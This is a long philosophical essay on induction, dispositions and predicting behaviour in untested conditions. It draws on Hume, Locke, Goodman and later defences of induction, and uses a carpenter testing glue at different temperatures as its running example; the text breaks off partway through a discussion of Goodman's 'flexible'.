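# Induction, dispositions and behaviour in circumstances not yet observed

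## Dispositions, observed likeness and three kinds of new case

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. People rely on it when they expect a bridge that has carried lorries for forty years to carry the next one, or a drug that helped earlier patients to help the next patient. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning could support such expectations, and found none. Philosophers have argued over his answer ever since. In practice, much of the trouble comes from the narrower problem that two things may look alike, or may have behaved alike on every occasion so far, and still behave differently once conditions change. How far anyone can foresee this concerns philosophers, statisticians, psychologists, doctors, engineers and, lately, the people who test AI systems.

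A thing's dispositions, or powers, are what it would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A glass tumbler that sits unbroken in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile the whole time. The circumstance in which a disposition shows itself is its triggering condition (here, a blow), and the behaviour that shows it is its manifestation (the shattering). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) remarks that there is something mysterious about such properties, because objects can differ in them by virtue of merely possible behaviour. For example, an ordinary tumbler is fragile and a toughened one is not, even if neither is ever struck and nothing they do reveals the difference.

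### The simple conditional analysis

Suppose a carpenter buys a tube of glue, joins pairs of wooden blocks with it, and hangs weights from each joint until it gives way. She does this at 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, and each time the joint holds up to 20 kilograms.

The word "strong" on the tube of glue, like "fragile" and "soluble", names a disposition without specifying a triggering condition or a manifestation. Philosophers distinguish such conventional dispositions from canonical ones, which specify both, as in "the disposition to dissolve in response to being put into water". Restating a conventional disposition in canonical terms can be awkward. Fragility surely covers shattering when struck, but it is less clear whether it covers the collapse of a house of cards or breaking when twisted. For the glue, the carpenter can simply choose which load and temperature to specify. The disposition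 to hold 20 kilograms at 20 degrees is different from the disposition to hold 20 kilograms at 5 below zero, and a glue may have only the first.

For a disposition spelled out in this way there is a well-known definition, the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle and W. V. Quine both endorsed:

> A thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M were it in C.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Rudolf Carnap tried to introduce dispositional words without using "would", relying instead on what observers can record. His rule for "soluble" was that if a thing is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This works for a sugar lump in tea. It doesn't determine whether a lump still in the bowl is soluble, a gap that Carnap accepted and many others did not. Shortening the rule to "a soluble thing is one that dissolves if put into water" does not help when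 "if" has its meaning in logic, where a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" clause is false. Every stone that nobody ever wets would then count as soluble. Philosophers eventually gave up on such definitions and turned to counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise.

The simple analysis has its own counterexamples. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a device, the "electro-fink", that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live at that moment. If a conductor touched the wire, the wire would conduct. So the analysis counts it as disposed to conduct when touched, and yet it is dead. David Lewis described a styrofoam dish within earshot of a man who hates the sound that styrofoam makes when struck, and who tears up any dish that makes it. Strike the dish and it will end in pieces, though it is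 not fragile. (There are also masks, such as packing material that keeps a fragile glass whole.)

On Lewis's repaired analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in C when it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. A live wire has such a property in its free electrons, but the dead wire has none. The repair handles finks, but critics have objected that it does not handle masks or the styrofoam dish. Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They hold that the dish near the styrofoam-hater is disposed to break when struck, but lacks the disposition to break when struck with no such person about. Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, abandons the conditional form and identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone, so that a fragile vase is one that can break easily.

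This dispute matters less for prediction than one might expect, because everyone in it agrees about what would happen if somebody struck the dish and disagrees only about whether to attribute the outcome to the dish. A carpenter who needs to know whether a joint will hold wants the conditional, with the surroundings included in C. If she learns only that the glue can hold 20 kilograms, she still needs to know under what conditions. But the styrofoam case does matter for evidence. Someone who had watched a hundred such dishes being struck in that room would have seen every one break, yet would be badly wrong about how the same kind of dish behaves in the room next door.

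### What a record of tests covers

Each row in the carpenter's notebook records a condition that occurred and what the joint did in it. Her question is what the joint would do at every temperature, and even a more carefully kept notebook would have no row for most temperatures. In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1954), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman saw that the step from displayed behaviour to undisplayed dispositions closely resembles the step from past to future. He treated both as parts of one general problem, how to pass from a given set of cases to a wider set.

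In its simplest form, which Henderson sets out in *The Problem of Induction*, an inductive inference goes from "all observed instances of A have been B" to "the next instance of A will be B". For example, all observed joints made with this glue have held 20 kilograms, so the next one will too.

The trouble is that other conclusions fit the notebook equally well. Take two rules for the greatest load L, in kilograms, that a joint will hold at temperature T:

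- L = 20
- L = 20 + 0.001 × (T − 10) × (T − 20) × (T − 30)

At 10, 20 and 30 degrees one of the brackets is zero, so the two rules agree exactly with each other and with every test. At 15 degrees they differ by less than half a kilogram. At 5 below zero the first rule still gives 20 kilograms and the second gives about 7, so a 15-kilogram shelf would stay up under the first rule and fall under the second. This is called underdetermination, which means that the same observations fit several hypotheses that disagree about unobserved cases. A test at 5 below zero would eliminate at least one of these two rules, but infinitely many others would still fit the results at all four temperatures.

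The second rule is contrived, and no carpenter would believe it. But the rule "20 kilograms down to freezing point and almost nothing below" also fits the records in the notebook, and a chemist might take it seriously.

The rules differ more outside the tested range because no test there constrains them. Extrapolation is induction to a case outside the range of conditions already observed. In 1831 the astronomer John Herschel warned that a law derived from a small part of the scale will in all probability be very misleading at the extremes. His example was air. Experimenters had compressed it to a fiftieth of its volume or less, and throughout that range its density had stayed proportional to the pressure. Herschel had no measurement that contradicted this law, but he denied that it could be strictly true. If it were, air could be compressed without limit, whereas analogy with other substances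 strongly suggested that it would turn liquid long before the pressure became enormous.

### Another tube, another year, a frost

The carpenter may want to rely on her tests in three kinds of new case. She may open another tube that looks just like the old one, come back to the old tube a year later, or use the old tube the next day in a frost. Relying on the tests can go wrong in a different way in each case.

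Another tube may have the same colour and smell but contain a different resin because the manufacturer changed it. Hume raised this worry about bread. He argued that past experience covers only particular objects in a particular period, and that other objects may resemble them only in appearance.

Hume put later times under the same doubt, and here a distinction from physics is useful. James Clerk Maxwell, in *Matter and Motion* (1876), considered what the maxim "the same causes will always produce the same effects" could mean, given that no event ever happens twice. His answer was that a mere difference of time or place makes no difference to what happens. Only differences in the nature, configuration or motion of the bodies do. If that is right, a year as such cannot weaken glue. What can weaken it is something that went on in the tube during the year, such as solvent escaping past the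 cap. (Hume would ask what entitles anyone to Maxwell's maxim, and the maxim cannot answer that.)

So the carpenter's question is much the same for another tube as for a later year. Does the glue in her hand have whatever made the tested glue hold? If it does, and the workshop is at 20 degrees, she can use the maxim to predict that it will hold 20 kilograms.

The frost is a different kind of case. Suppose she knows that the tube is the same one, a day older and chemically unchanged. The glue is then no different from the glue she tested, but she knows that the condition is different. Hume gives a similar case in his essay *Of Miracles*, where an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports he hears about the effects of frost. Hume thought that the prince "reasoned justly". The prince had seen water only in a warm climate, where it was always liquid, so the reports neither contradicted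 his experience nor conformed to it. Cold was, for him, nature in an unknown situation. Hume says that putting water in such a situation is making a new experiment, and that analogy can supply only a conjecture about the outcome.

A condition can be untried without being extreme. If the carpenter ran all the 30-degree tests in a dry July and all the 10-degree tests in a wet November, wet weather at 30 degrees is untried.

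| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| **Hot (30 degrees)** | Tried: holds 20 kg | Never tried |
| **Cold (10 degrees)** | Never tried | Tried: holds 20 kg |

She has used the glue in heat and in the wet, but never in both at once, so a hot, wet day is a new case. She could miss this if she checks each feature against her notebook separately, because both 30 degrees and "wet" are in it. If moisture gets into this glue only when the glue is warm, neither the July joints nor the November joints would have shown it. The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features of two values each give 1,024 combinations, and two well-chosen tests can cover every value of every feature while leaving 1,022 combinations untried.

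### Whether the difference matters

Every new case differs from the old ones in some respect, such as the date, the carpenter's apron or the phase of the moon. Nearly all such differences have no effect on the glue, and if they all did, nobody could learn anything from a test. Before predicting behaviour under an untried condition, we therefore have to settle whether the new condition affects that behaviour.

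The maxim "like causes have like effects" does not help settle this, because the carpenter must first decide whether a joint at 5 below zero is a like cause to a joint at 10 degrees. If cold makes no difference to the glue, the joints are relevantly alike and she should expect 20 kilograms. If cold does make a difference, she cannot use the maxim to work out the load at 5 below zero. The inference from "all observed A have been B" has the same gap. The frosty joint is the next A if A is "joints made with this glue", but it is not an A if A is "joints made with this glue between 10 and 30 degrees". Both descriptions are true of every joint she has tested.

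Her three equal readings are some evidence that temperature matters little between 10 and 30 degrees. To infer that the load should be close to 20 kilograms at 5 below zero, fifteen degrees from her coldest test, she must also assume that similar causes produce similar effects. Maxwell saw that this is true only where small variations in the starting circumstances produce small variations in the result. In his 1873 essay on determinism and free will, he called such systems stable. In an unstable system, an infinitely small variation in the present state may bring about a finite difference later, so approximate knowledge of the present state is not enough to predict what will happen. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside, and the spark that sets a forest alight.

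A glue's steady response over twenty degrees does not guarantee a steady response over the next fifteen as the workshop gets colder. Hume noticed that water hardens suddenly at the freezing point rather than gradually as it cools, which is why he thought a rational person from a warm country would not expect it. Many wood glues contain water, which may turn to ice when the workshop cools from 1 degree to 1 below zero, a change only a fifth as large as the gap between the carpenter's neighbouring tests.

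## Hume's argument that appearances do not disclose powers

### Locke and the parts too small to see

The carpenter has to test her glue because she cannot tell from its colour and smell what it will hold. Half a century before Hume, the English philosopher John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) that people cannot tell such things because what a body does depends on the size, shape, texture and motion of parts too small to perceive. He wrote that we know the colour, taste and smell of sage and hemlock as clearly as we know a circle or a triangle, but still cannot tell from these qualities what effects either plant will have.

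Locke took this picture from the chemist Robert Boyle. In his *Introduction* (2007) to the Oxford edition of Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Peter Millican explains that Boyle thought every substance consisted of the same universal matter, divided into minute "corpuscles". Gold and water would differ only in the shape, arrangement and motion of their corpuscles. On this view a lump of gold is a kind of machine, and someone who could see its inner workings might predict what it would do.

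A watchmaker can tell beforehand that a scrap of paper laid on the balance will stop a watch until someone removes it. Locke thought that if we knew the parts of "rhubarb, hemlock, opium, and a man" equally well, we could tell beforehand that rhubarb will purge, hemlock kill and opium bring sleep, since these effects depend on the man's parts as well as the drug's. He also thought it might then be no harder for us to see why nitric acid dissolves silver but not gold than it is for a locksmith to see why one key opens a lock and another does not.

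Since nobody can see such parts, Locke concluded that we must rely on trials, and that trials give no certainty about the next case. For example, gold is yellow, heavy, malleable, fusible and "fixed", meaning that it does not evaporate in a fire. Locke allowed that a piece of metal with four of these qualities may very probably have the fifth, but he denied that anyone could know this for certain without testing the metal.

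### The argument in steps

Hume put his own argument twice, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and then more simply in the *Enquiry*, whose fourth section is the *Sceptical Doubts*. The earlier version, in the section *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, starts from a question about psychology. When we see a flame and expect heat, does reason take us from the one to the other, or does the imagination do it by association? Together, the two versions come to this:

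1. Nobody can discover what an object will do by inspecting it, however closely.
2. People learn what it does from experience, which shows only that certain sensible qualities and certain effects went together in the cases observed.
3. To pass from those cases to a new one, they must suppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. This is the uniformity principle.
4. No demonstration can establish the uniformity principle, because its denial involves no contradiction.
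5. No argument from experience can establish it, because every such argument takes it for granted.
6. Demonstration and argument from experience are the only kinds of reasoning that could do the job.
7. So no reasoning leads from the observed cases to the new one.

The claim about inspection is easiest to accept for unfamiliar things. Even with perfect powers of reasoning, Adam could not have worked out from the clearness of a pool that he might drown in it, or from the glow of a fire that it could burn him. Somebody who knew no physics would never discover by looking at two smooth slabs of marble that, when placed together, they are hard to pull straight apart but slide off each other easily.

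Hume argued that nobody who had never watched a collision could tell that a billiard ball must move when another strikes it. We think we could because we have watched bodies collide since infancy, and we notice our ignorance least where habit is strongest. Without that experience, we could just as well imagine both balls stopping dead, or the first one returning in a straight line. The motion of the second ball is a different event from the motion of the first, and nobody can discover one by studying the other.

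To call a ball solid is to say what it would do if another body pressed on it, and people learn that by pressing on things. So anyone who argues that the first ball cannot pass through the second because both are solid is already relying on experience. Even if we grant that the balls are solid, many outcomes remain possible.

"Bread like this has always nourished me" and "other bread like this will nourish me" are different statements. Hume conceded that everyone infers the second from the first, and even that they may do so justly, but he wanted to know what connects them. The uniformity principle is meant to provide that connection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that if we had this principle, we could combine it with "every A so far has been B" and "this is an A" to deduce "this will be B".

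The conclusion about a new case follows from the uniformity principle only once someone has said in what respect that case must resemble the old ones. Goodman's new riddle concerns this gap, and John Norton has denied that induction rests on any single general principle. But Hume's argument does not need the principle. As Henderson points out, we can ask directly what would prove that the next loaf will nourish, and the same two kinds of proof, demonstrative and probable, fail.

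Demonstration is reasoning of the sort found in geometry, whose conclusions nobody can deny without contradiction. Hume said that he could clearly conceive of something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire. He could also conceive of all the trees flourishing in December and January and decaying in May and June. Whatever we can clearly conceive involves no contradiction, so no demonstration can rule it out. Oaks planted in New Zealand do come into leaf for December and lose their leaves around May, which a Scot who had spent a lifetime watching every oak in Scotland would not have expected.

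Immanuel Kant replied to Hume that reasoning in advance of experience can establish more than Hume allowed. In Kant's view, we could not have experience without the concept of causation, so we can know before looking that events have causes. Even if he was right, the carpenter would know only that something determines what her joint does in the frost, and she would still have to find out what it is.

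The remaining option is to argue from experience that nature has been uniform every day so far and will therefore be uniform tomorrow. But this infers something about an unobserved day from observed ones, so it assumes what it sets out to prove. A gambler who always expects the opposite of what has happened before could defend his rule in the same way. If his friends point out that the rule has failed every time, he can reply that, according to the rule, it should therefore succeed next time. Neither his argument nor ours can persuade anyone who does not already accept the rule it defends.

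Leibniz had noticed part of this in 1670. He wrote that if we learned by induction that like causes have like effects, we would need a further principle to support that induction, and so on to infinity. He concluded that reason must supply the principle. Hume agreed about the infinite regress but denied that reason could stop it.

### Past effects and present powers

A critic may object that the argument so far mentions only qualities and effects, and leaves out whatever connects them. Hume states this objection himself in the *Treatise*. Applied to bread, the critic's argument is that bread has nourished people, that it could not have done so without a power to nourish, and that this power necessarily produces its effect. The critic concludes that when we meet bread again, we may infer that it will nourish us.

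Most people think about glue this way. The joints held, so something in the glue must make them hold, and it will hold the next joint too. This reasoning has an obvious attraction as a reply to Hume. The carpenter infers from the past effects a feature that the glue had all along, and she predicts the next effect from that feature instead of just extending past cases to the future.

One might object that "power" is an empty word. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a 1673 play, in which a character says that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue". Hume had similar objections. He thought that the idea of production was the same as the idea of causation, so that a "power of production" added nothing. But he did not want one part of his system to depend on another, so for the sake of argument he granted that a past effect implies a power and that the power is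 connected with its effect.

Hume replied that the past effect shows, at most, that one particular object had the power at one particular instant. The power is not among the object's sensible qualities, and those are all we observe in the new case. A loaf on the table looks like yesterday's loaf, but the opponent still has to show that it has the same power. If the opponent adds that, in our experience, objects keep their powers and like objects have like powers, Hume asks why we may extend that experience to the present loaf, and he can repeat the question indefinitely.

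In the *Enquiry*, Hume argued more bluntly that a body's hidden nature and all its effects can change while it still looks and feels the same. "This happens sometimes, and with regard to some objects", he wrote, and he asked why it might not happen always and with regard to all. He gave no examples, but a flat battery looks like a charged one, and a vaccine left overnight in a warm van may look like a potent one.

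The move from "sometimes" to "always" is questionable. We find out that a battery is flat by putting it into a torch that works with other batteries, so our evidence that one thing has changed depends on other things having stayed the same. If everything's powers changed at once, we could not have gathered the evidence that some things' powers change. Hume can accept this, because he claimed only that no argument rules out such a change, not that it was likely. Even if powers only sometimes change, that is a problem for anyone who has to rely on a battery or a vaccine.

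In *Of knowledge* and the pages that follow it, Hume considered how we judge that an object is the same one after we have looked away. Even perfect resemblance does not settle this, so we ask whether such resemblance is common in objects of that sort, and whether any cause could have produced a change. The carpenter has to make this judgment about whether the tube of glue on her bench is the one she tested. Factories make thousands of identical tubes, and an apprentice may have used up the old one and replaced it. She can weigh these possibilities sensibly, but in doing so she relies on what experience has taught her about factories and apprentices.

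Even if we grant the opponent that the glue had a power and still has it, and that every similar tube has it too, the tests imply only a power to hold 20 kilograms at the temperatures tested. Holding that weight in a frost is a different disposition. Hume did not need this point, because he was asking whether the power was still there.

Some recent philosophers have tried to supply the connection that Hume found missing. Brian Ellis, in *Scientific Essentialism* (2001), argued that natural kinds have certain dispositions as part of their essence. If dissolving in water is part of the essence of common salt, then salt that cannot dissolve in water is as impossible as a triangle with four sides, although it takes chemistry to discover this. Hume would say that we can conceive of salt staying whole in water, and the essentialist would answer that we are then conceiving of a different substance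 that looks like salt.

If that is right, salt can never lose the power. But we cannot tell from the appearance of the crystals on the spoon whether they are salt. In *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction* (2011), Helen Beebee raised the broader difficulty that the essentialist must already use induction to get from the samples we have examined to an essence that every sample has, now and later.

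Someone who accepts the essences regardless can infer a good deal about some new cases. If one pure sample of a compound has been tested at 5 below zero, she can infer how every other pure sample behaves at that temperature. If no sample has been tested there, she knows only that they will all behave the same way, not what they will do.

David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster instead defend induction by appealing to laws of nature. If a coin landed heads a thousand times in a row, we would look for a cause rather than put it down to luck. Similarly, they argue, the best explanation of a long, unbroken regularity is that some law requires it. Once we have inferred the law, we can deduce that the next case will fit. They regard inference to the best explanation as different from the extrapolation that Hume attacked, and as justified independently of experience. Henderson quotes Armstrong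 as holding that inferring to the best explanation is part of being rational.

Beebee objects here too, arguing that a law that bread nourishes only until midnight tonight would explain our experience of bread so far just as well as a law with no time limit. Defenders of Armstrong's view can answer that the midnight cut-off would itself be a mystery, which makes the time-limited law a worse explanation. This answer is plausible when the limit is a date, particularly to anyone who shares Maxwell's view that a difference in time alone changes nothing.

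The claim that a law with a limit would be mysterious is much less plausible when the limit is a temperature, because water obeys several laws with a limit at its freezing point. "This glue holds 20 kilograms" and "this glue holds 20 kilograms while its water is liquid" both explain the results in the carpenter's notebook, and the second may be the better explanation if she knows that the glue contains water. The appeal to laws therefore supports her most when she uses the same glue on another warm day. In a frost, she first has to find out which law she has been observing.

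### Whether sight of the parts would help

Hume's argument concerns what we can learn from sensible qualities. Locke had hoped to go beyond those qualities and know the minute parts that lie behind them. We should ask whether Hume's argument also defeats that hope, or only shows how much we need the knowledge Locke wanted.

Locke wrote that if we could discover the shape, size, texture and motion of the minute parts of two bodies, we would know several of their operations on each other "without trial", as we now know the properties of a square or a triangle. The billiard balls are the right example to set against this claim, because they are large, visible bodies with a definite shape, size and motion, and they act on each other by impact, as Locke supposed the corpuscles do. If nobody can work out in advance what one ball will do to another, then a microscope that showed corpuscles as clearly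 as we see billiard balls would not let us work out in advance what one corpuscle will do to another.

The watchmaker, too, knows from handling brass that the teeth of cogwheels will push one another round instead of crumbling or sticking fast. He did not deduce this from their shape. Hume made much the same point about applied mathematics. Geometry helps engineers calculate the right dimensions for the parts of a machine, but they have to start from laws of motion discovered by experience.

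Locke himself gave up much of the strong hope a few pages after the rhubarb passage. He could not conceive how any shape or motion of particles could produce a sweet taste or a yellow colour. He also admitted that he could find no natural connection in the way the parts of matter hold together, or even in "the original rules and communication of motion". He attributed these to the will of "the Wise Architect" and concluded that we can have only experimental knowledge of them. Millican therefore treats the passage on knowledge without trial as theoretical speculation, and notes that Locke never seriously tried to deduce physical laws by pure reason.

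We can still hope to use experience of other things to predict how an untested thing will behave. Someone who has learned from experience how brass wheels, springs and balances behave can predict what a scrap of paper will do inside a watch she has never seen before. Hume left room for this when he wrote that the best human reason can do is to trace many particular effects back to a few general causes, such as gravity, elasticity and the communication of motion by impact. If we could trace the effects of rhubarb back to causes of that kind, our expectations about rhubarb would depend on everything we have seen fall, stretch or collide, as well as on the experience of people who had eaten it.

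That is a gain, but it does not remove Hume's problem. Anyone who reasons this way must still assume that the general causes will keep working as they have, and that they work the same way in the new place. The second assumption failed in the case Locke had in mind. By the early twentieth century physicists had good evidence about the parts of the atom, and applied to them the laws they had learned from larger bodies. According to those laws, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and spiral inwards almost at once, so no atom could last. Atoms do last, and physicists needed the new laws of quantum mechanics to explain why.

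### Eggs and custom

If we do not get from past cases to new ones by reasoning, we must do it some other way, since we all do it. Hume found a clue in the fact that we feel sure of a particular result only after a long run of uniform trials. "Nothing so like as eggs", he wrote, yet nobody concludes from their looks that they will all taste the same. If we were relying on reasoning, he argued, we should be able to conclude from one instance whatever we conclude from a hundred that are no different from it, just as a geometer who has studied one circle reaches the same conclusions as if she had surveyed every circle in the universe.

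Hume's contrast between one case and a hundred does not prove that reason plays no part in the inference. A hundred real trials are never identical, because the eggs come from different hens and the cook boils them on different days. If all of them taste good, she has learned that the hen and the day made little difference, which she could not have learned from one egg. Even exact repetition can be informative. If one egg in ten were bad and each came from the basket at random, the chance of a hundred good ones in a row would be less than one in 30,000. Probabilistic replies to Hume begin from calculations of this sort, but they too must assume something about how the next egg relates to the basket. These objections do not affect the numbered argument.

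In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that we infer the future from the past by custom, or habit. He imagines a person of the strongest intelligence who arrives suddenly in the world. At first this person sees only one event after another and can predict nothing. After seeing flame and heat together many times, the person meets a flame and at once expects heat. Repetition has made the sight of flame bring the thought of heat, though the person has discovered neither the secret power by which flame heats nor an argument that it will.

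Repeated experience leads us to think of the usual effect and to believe that it will follow. Hume took this belief to be a feeling. We can imagine, without contradiction, a moving billiard ball stopping dead when it touches another. But the picture of the second ball moving off is steadier and more forceful, and for Hume that difference is the belief that it will move. We cannot choose whether to feel it, and Hume compared it with the love we feel when somebody does us a kindness. He did not claim to know why repetition has this effect on the mind, and he thought that enquiry might have to stop there.

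Custom explains both why the carpenter trusts her glue and how she might go wrong. On Hume's account, her expectation depends on how things look, so she will trust any glued joint that looks like the tested ones. If she does not notice the frost, or has never seen frost affect glue, nothing in the habit itself makes her hesitate. Her confidence reflects what she is used to, and she may feel it just as strongly about a joint in an untried condition.

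Custom can also work indirectly. In the *Treatise*, Hume allowed that we can learn a cause from a single experiment if we make it with judgement and carefully remove every irrelevant circumstance. One instance cannot form a habit, but Hume held that millions of experiments support our general belief that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, and that we apply this belief to the single experiment. This would let the carpenter rely on one careful test at 20 degrees when she makes other joints at 20 degrees.

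### The rule about degrees

Since some habits mislead, Hume gave eight rules for telling better inferences from worse in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*. According to the sixth, when two similar objects have different effects, the difference must come from some respect in which the objects differ. If one of two identical-looking tubes of glue fails, a carpenter should therefore look for what distinguishes them instead of concluding that glue is unpredictable.

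Hume's seventh rule is that when an effect grows or shrinks with its cause, we should regard it as made up of several smaller effects, each of which comes from a part of the cause. If two shovels of coal warm a room more than one does, each shovel contributes some of the warmth. Hume warned against drawing such a conclusion from a few experiments. A certain degree of heat gives pleasure, and reducing the heat reduces the pleasure. It does not follow that more heat will always give more pleasure, because beyond a certain degree the pleasure "degenerates into pain".

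Suppose a bather finds water chilly at 26°C, pleasant at 32°C and delightful at 38°C. If she extends the pattern, she should expect water at 50°C to be even more delightful, but it will scald her within minutes.

UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* describe the correlation in the heat example as imperfect. That is true of the whole scale, but the correlation is perfect between 26 and 38 degrees, so someone who had bathed only in that range could not have known it was imperfect. Hume's phrase "a few experiments" is also a little misleading, since the bather needs a test at a different temperature, however many she has already made. She could take a thousand baths in that range without learning about the pain she would feel immediately on dipping a toe in hotter water.

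Hume's general advice fits this case better than his phrase does. He wrote that every phenomenon in nature comes mixed with many circumstances, and that we have to find out by new experiments whether each circumstance of the first experiment was essential to it. He warned that the same question applies to the new experiments, and that rules of this kind are easy to invent and extremely difficult to apply. The temperature was one circumstance of the carpenter's first test. To follow Hume's advice, she would have to change it and test again, so the advice gives her a way to learn about the frost but not to predict the result.

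### Explaining inference or condemning it

Hume argued that no reasoning supports any inference from experience, yet he also published rules for making such inferences well. Some scholars conclude that he never meant to condemn them. Henderson separates two conclusions that readers have drawn from the argument. The first is that no chain of reasoning leads from the observed cases to the next one, and the second is that the inference is therefore unjustified. The second needs the extra premise that an inference is unjustified unless a chain of reasoning supports it, and on this reading Hume did not accept that premise. He wanted to know which part of the mind produces these inferences, and he concluded that it was not reason.

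Good evidence supports this reading. The *Treatise* poses the question as a choice between reason and imagination as causes of belief. In the *Enquiry* Hume wrote that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, and he said of his own doubts, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point." His early readers also seem to have taken him this way, if the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right that almost nobody before the twentieth century thought he had a problem with induction. The philosopher C. D. Broad helped to change that in 1926, when he called the justification of induction a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic.

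Other passages are harder to reconcile with this reading. Hume said that the opponent's reasoning about powers "had no just foundation", and that if we suspect the course of nature may change, "all experience becomes useless". Here he seems to be judging whether we are entitled to our conclusions. Millican takes a middle position. In his view, custom overcomes the sceptical doubts without addressing them, because we make the inferences by instinct and doubts about reason cannot stop us. He thinks Hume then adopts custom as the standard for judging particular beliefs, and so can still call one belief superstitious and another sound.

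Bertrand Russell thought that unless someone could solve the problem of induction, there would be "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". Those who accept the gentler reading of Hume can reply that his rules mark many differences between sane and foolish expectations. But they have to judge those differences by a standard that itself comes from habit, and Russell would ask why someone who lacks that habit should adopt it.

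The dispute matters little for an untried condition. Suppose that Hume only explained inference and that our ordinary expectations need no defence. Then the carpenter's expectation about another warm day is acceptable. But she may have no settled expectation about the frost, or she may have two, one from her experience of this glue and one from her experience of things that freeze. Accepting that habit needs no defence does not help her choose between them.

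### Practical defences of induction

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's conclusion that induction has no proof, but argued that we should use it anyway. He compared us to a doctor whose patient will die without an operation. The doctor does not know whether the operation will work, but if anything can save the patient, the operation will.

Reichenbach applied this to frequencies. Suppose m of the first n joints have held. His rule is to estimate that the fraction m/n of joints will hold in the long run, and to revise the estimate as n grows. If the fraction approaches a limit as the series goes on, the estimates must eventually come as close to that limit as we like and stay there, because that is what it means for the fraction to have a limit. If the fraction does not approach a limit, there is none for any method to find, so we lose nothing by using the rule.

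The reasoning is valid, but it supports far too many rules. For example, it also supports a rule that gives the estimate (m/n) × (1 − 3/n). If the first three joints tested all hold, Reichenbach's rule gives the estimate that all joints will hold, while the rival rule gives the estimate that none will. After 3,000 joints the two estimates differ by at most a thousandth, and in the long run they reach the same limit. Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was simpler. But its simplicity does not make it any more likely to be right after three joints, and the carpenter has to put up her shelf after only a few tests.

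A frost makes her position worse. If one joint in a hundred has to bear its load in a frost, and every such joint fails while all the others hold, the fraction that holds settles at 99 per cent. Reichenbach's rule arrives at that figure. The estimate is accurate, but it does not show that a joint in the frost is certain to fail. She could keep a separate count for joints loaded in a frost, but before the first frost that count has no entries, so m/n is 0/0.

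Gerhard Schurz, in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), defends induction by comparing methods of prediction. He imagines a forecaster who can see what every available method predicts and how well each has done so far. She predicts a weighted average of their forecasts, giving more weight to the methods that have done better. Schurz calls this policy meta-induction. Theorems from machine learning show that, for suitable ways of scoring, her average score in the long run will be at least as good as that of the best method available to her. They hold for every possible sequence of events, so they do not assume that nature is uniform.

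Schurz then argues that a meta-inductivist has reason to favour ordinary inductive methods now, because they have so far done better than rivals such as clairvoyance. This is not circular, he says, because the theorem gives her a reason to rely on past records that does not itself depend on them. His reply to Hume assumes less about the world than the others considered here.

It is weakest for the carpenter at the first joint in the frost. Suppose she consults two methods, one that predicts 20 kilograms at every temperature and another that predicts 20 kilograms above freezing and nothing below. They have made the same predictions for every test in her notebook, so they have equal scores and she weights them equally. She therefore predicts 10 kilograms for 5 below zero. Whichever method is right, she will be wrong by 10 kilograms, and a 15-kilogram shelf may fall. This is consistent with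 the theorem, which concerns her average over a long series of forecasts, because one large error among thousands hardly changes that average.

If the two methods had also been used to forecast how other glues behave in the cold, their records might differ, and she would then have a reason to trust one more than the other. But somebody would first have had to test those glues in a frost.

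## Which observed likenesses support a prediction

### Mill's crows

Even if somebody had tested other glues in a frost, the carpenter would still have to decide whether her glue was like them in the way that mattered, and counting tests could not settle this. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made this point in *A System of Logic* (1843) by comparing a chemist's discovery with the colour of crows.

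When a chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, Mill wrote, we feel sure that every other sample will have them, though the chemist may have examined only one. Yet all the black crows that anyone has ever seen would not outweigh the word of one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in some unexplored region. Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while thousands without a known exception sometimes count for very little. He thought that whoever could answer would have solved the problem of induction. (His witness need not have gone far. Hooded crows, which are mostly grey, are common in Ireland.)

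Goodman gives a similar pair of cases in *The New Riddle of Induction*. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to expect that other pieces will. If one man in a lecture room is a third son, we have no reason to expect that the other men there are third sons. Both inferences go from "this A is B" to "the other A's are B", so their form cannot explain why one is good and the other bad.

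Finding a third son does bring "every man in this room is a third son" a step closer to proof, because it leaves one man fewer to check. Goodman denied that this amounts to confirmation, since the claim is no more credible about the men who remain. He compared it to the claim that 8497 is a prime number, the other side of the moon is flat and Elizabeth I's coronation fell on a Tuesday. Someone who established one part of this would learn nothing about the other parts. (As it happens they are all false, and 8497 is 29 times 293.)

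Philosophers call a property projectible if its observed instances support the prediction that further cases will have it. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the prediction that other pieces will, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think the other men are. To answer Mill, we would have to explain why some properties are projectible and others are not.

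### From "flexes" to "flexible"

Goodman came to this problem through dispositions. In the preceding lecture in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he considered the word "flexible". Suppose an engineer presses on some of the rods in a warehouse, and some flex while others fail to flex under the same pressure. Anyone watching can sort the pressed rods, but neither "flexes" nor "fails to flex" applies to a rod nobody has pressed. "Flexible" does apply to some unpressed rods, which makes the word useful to somebody choosing one.

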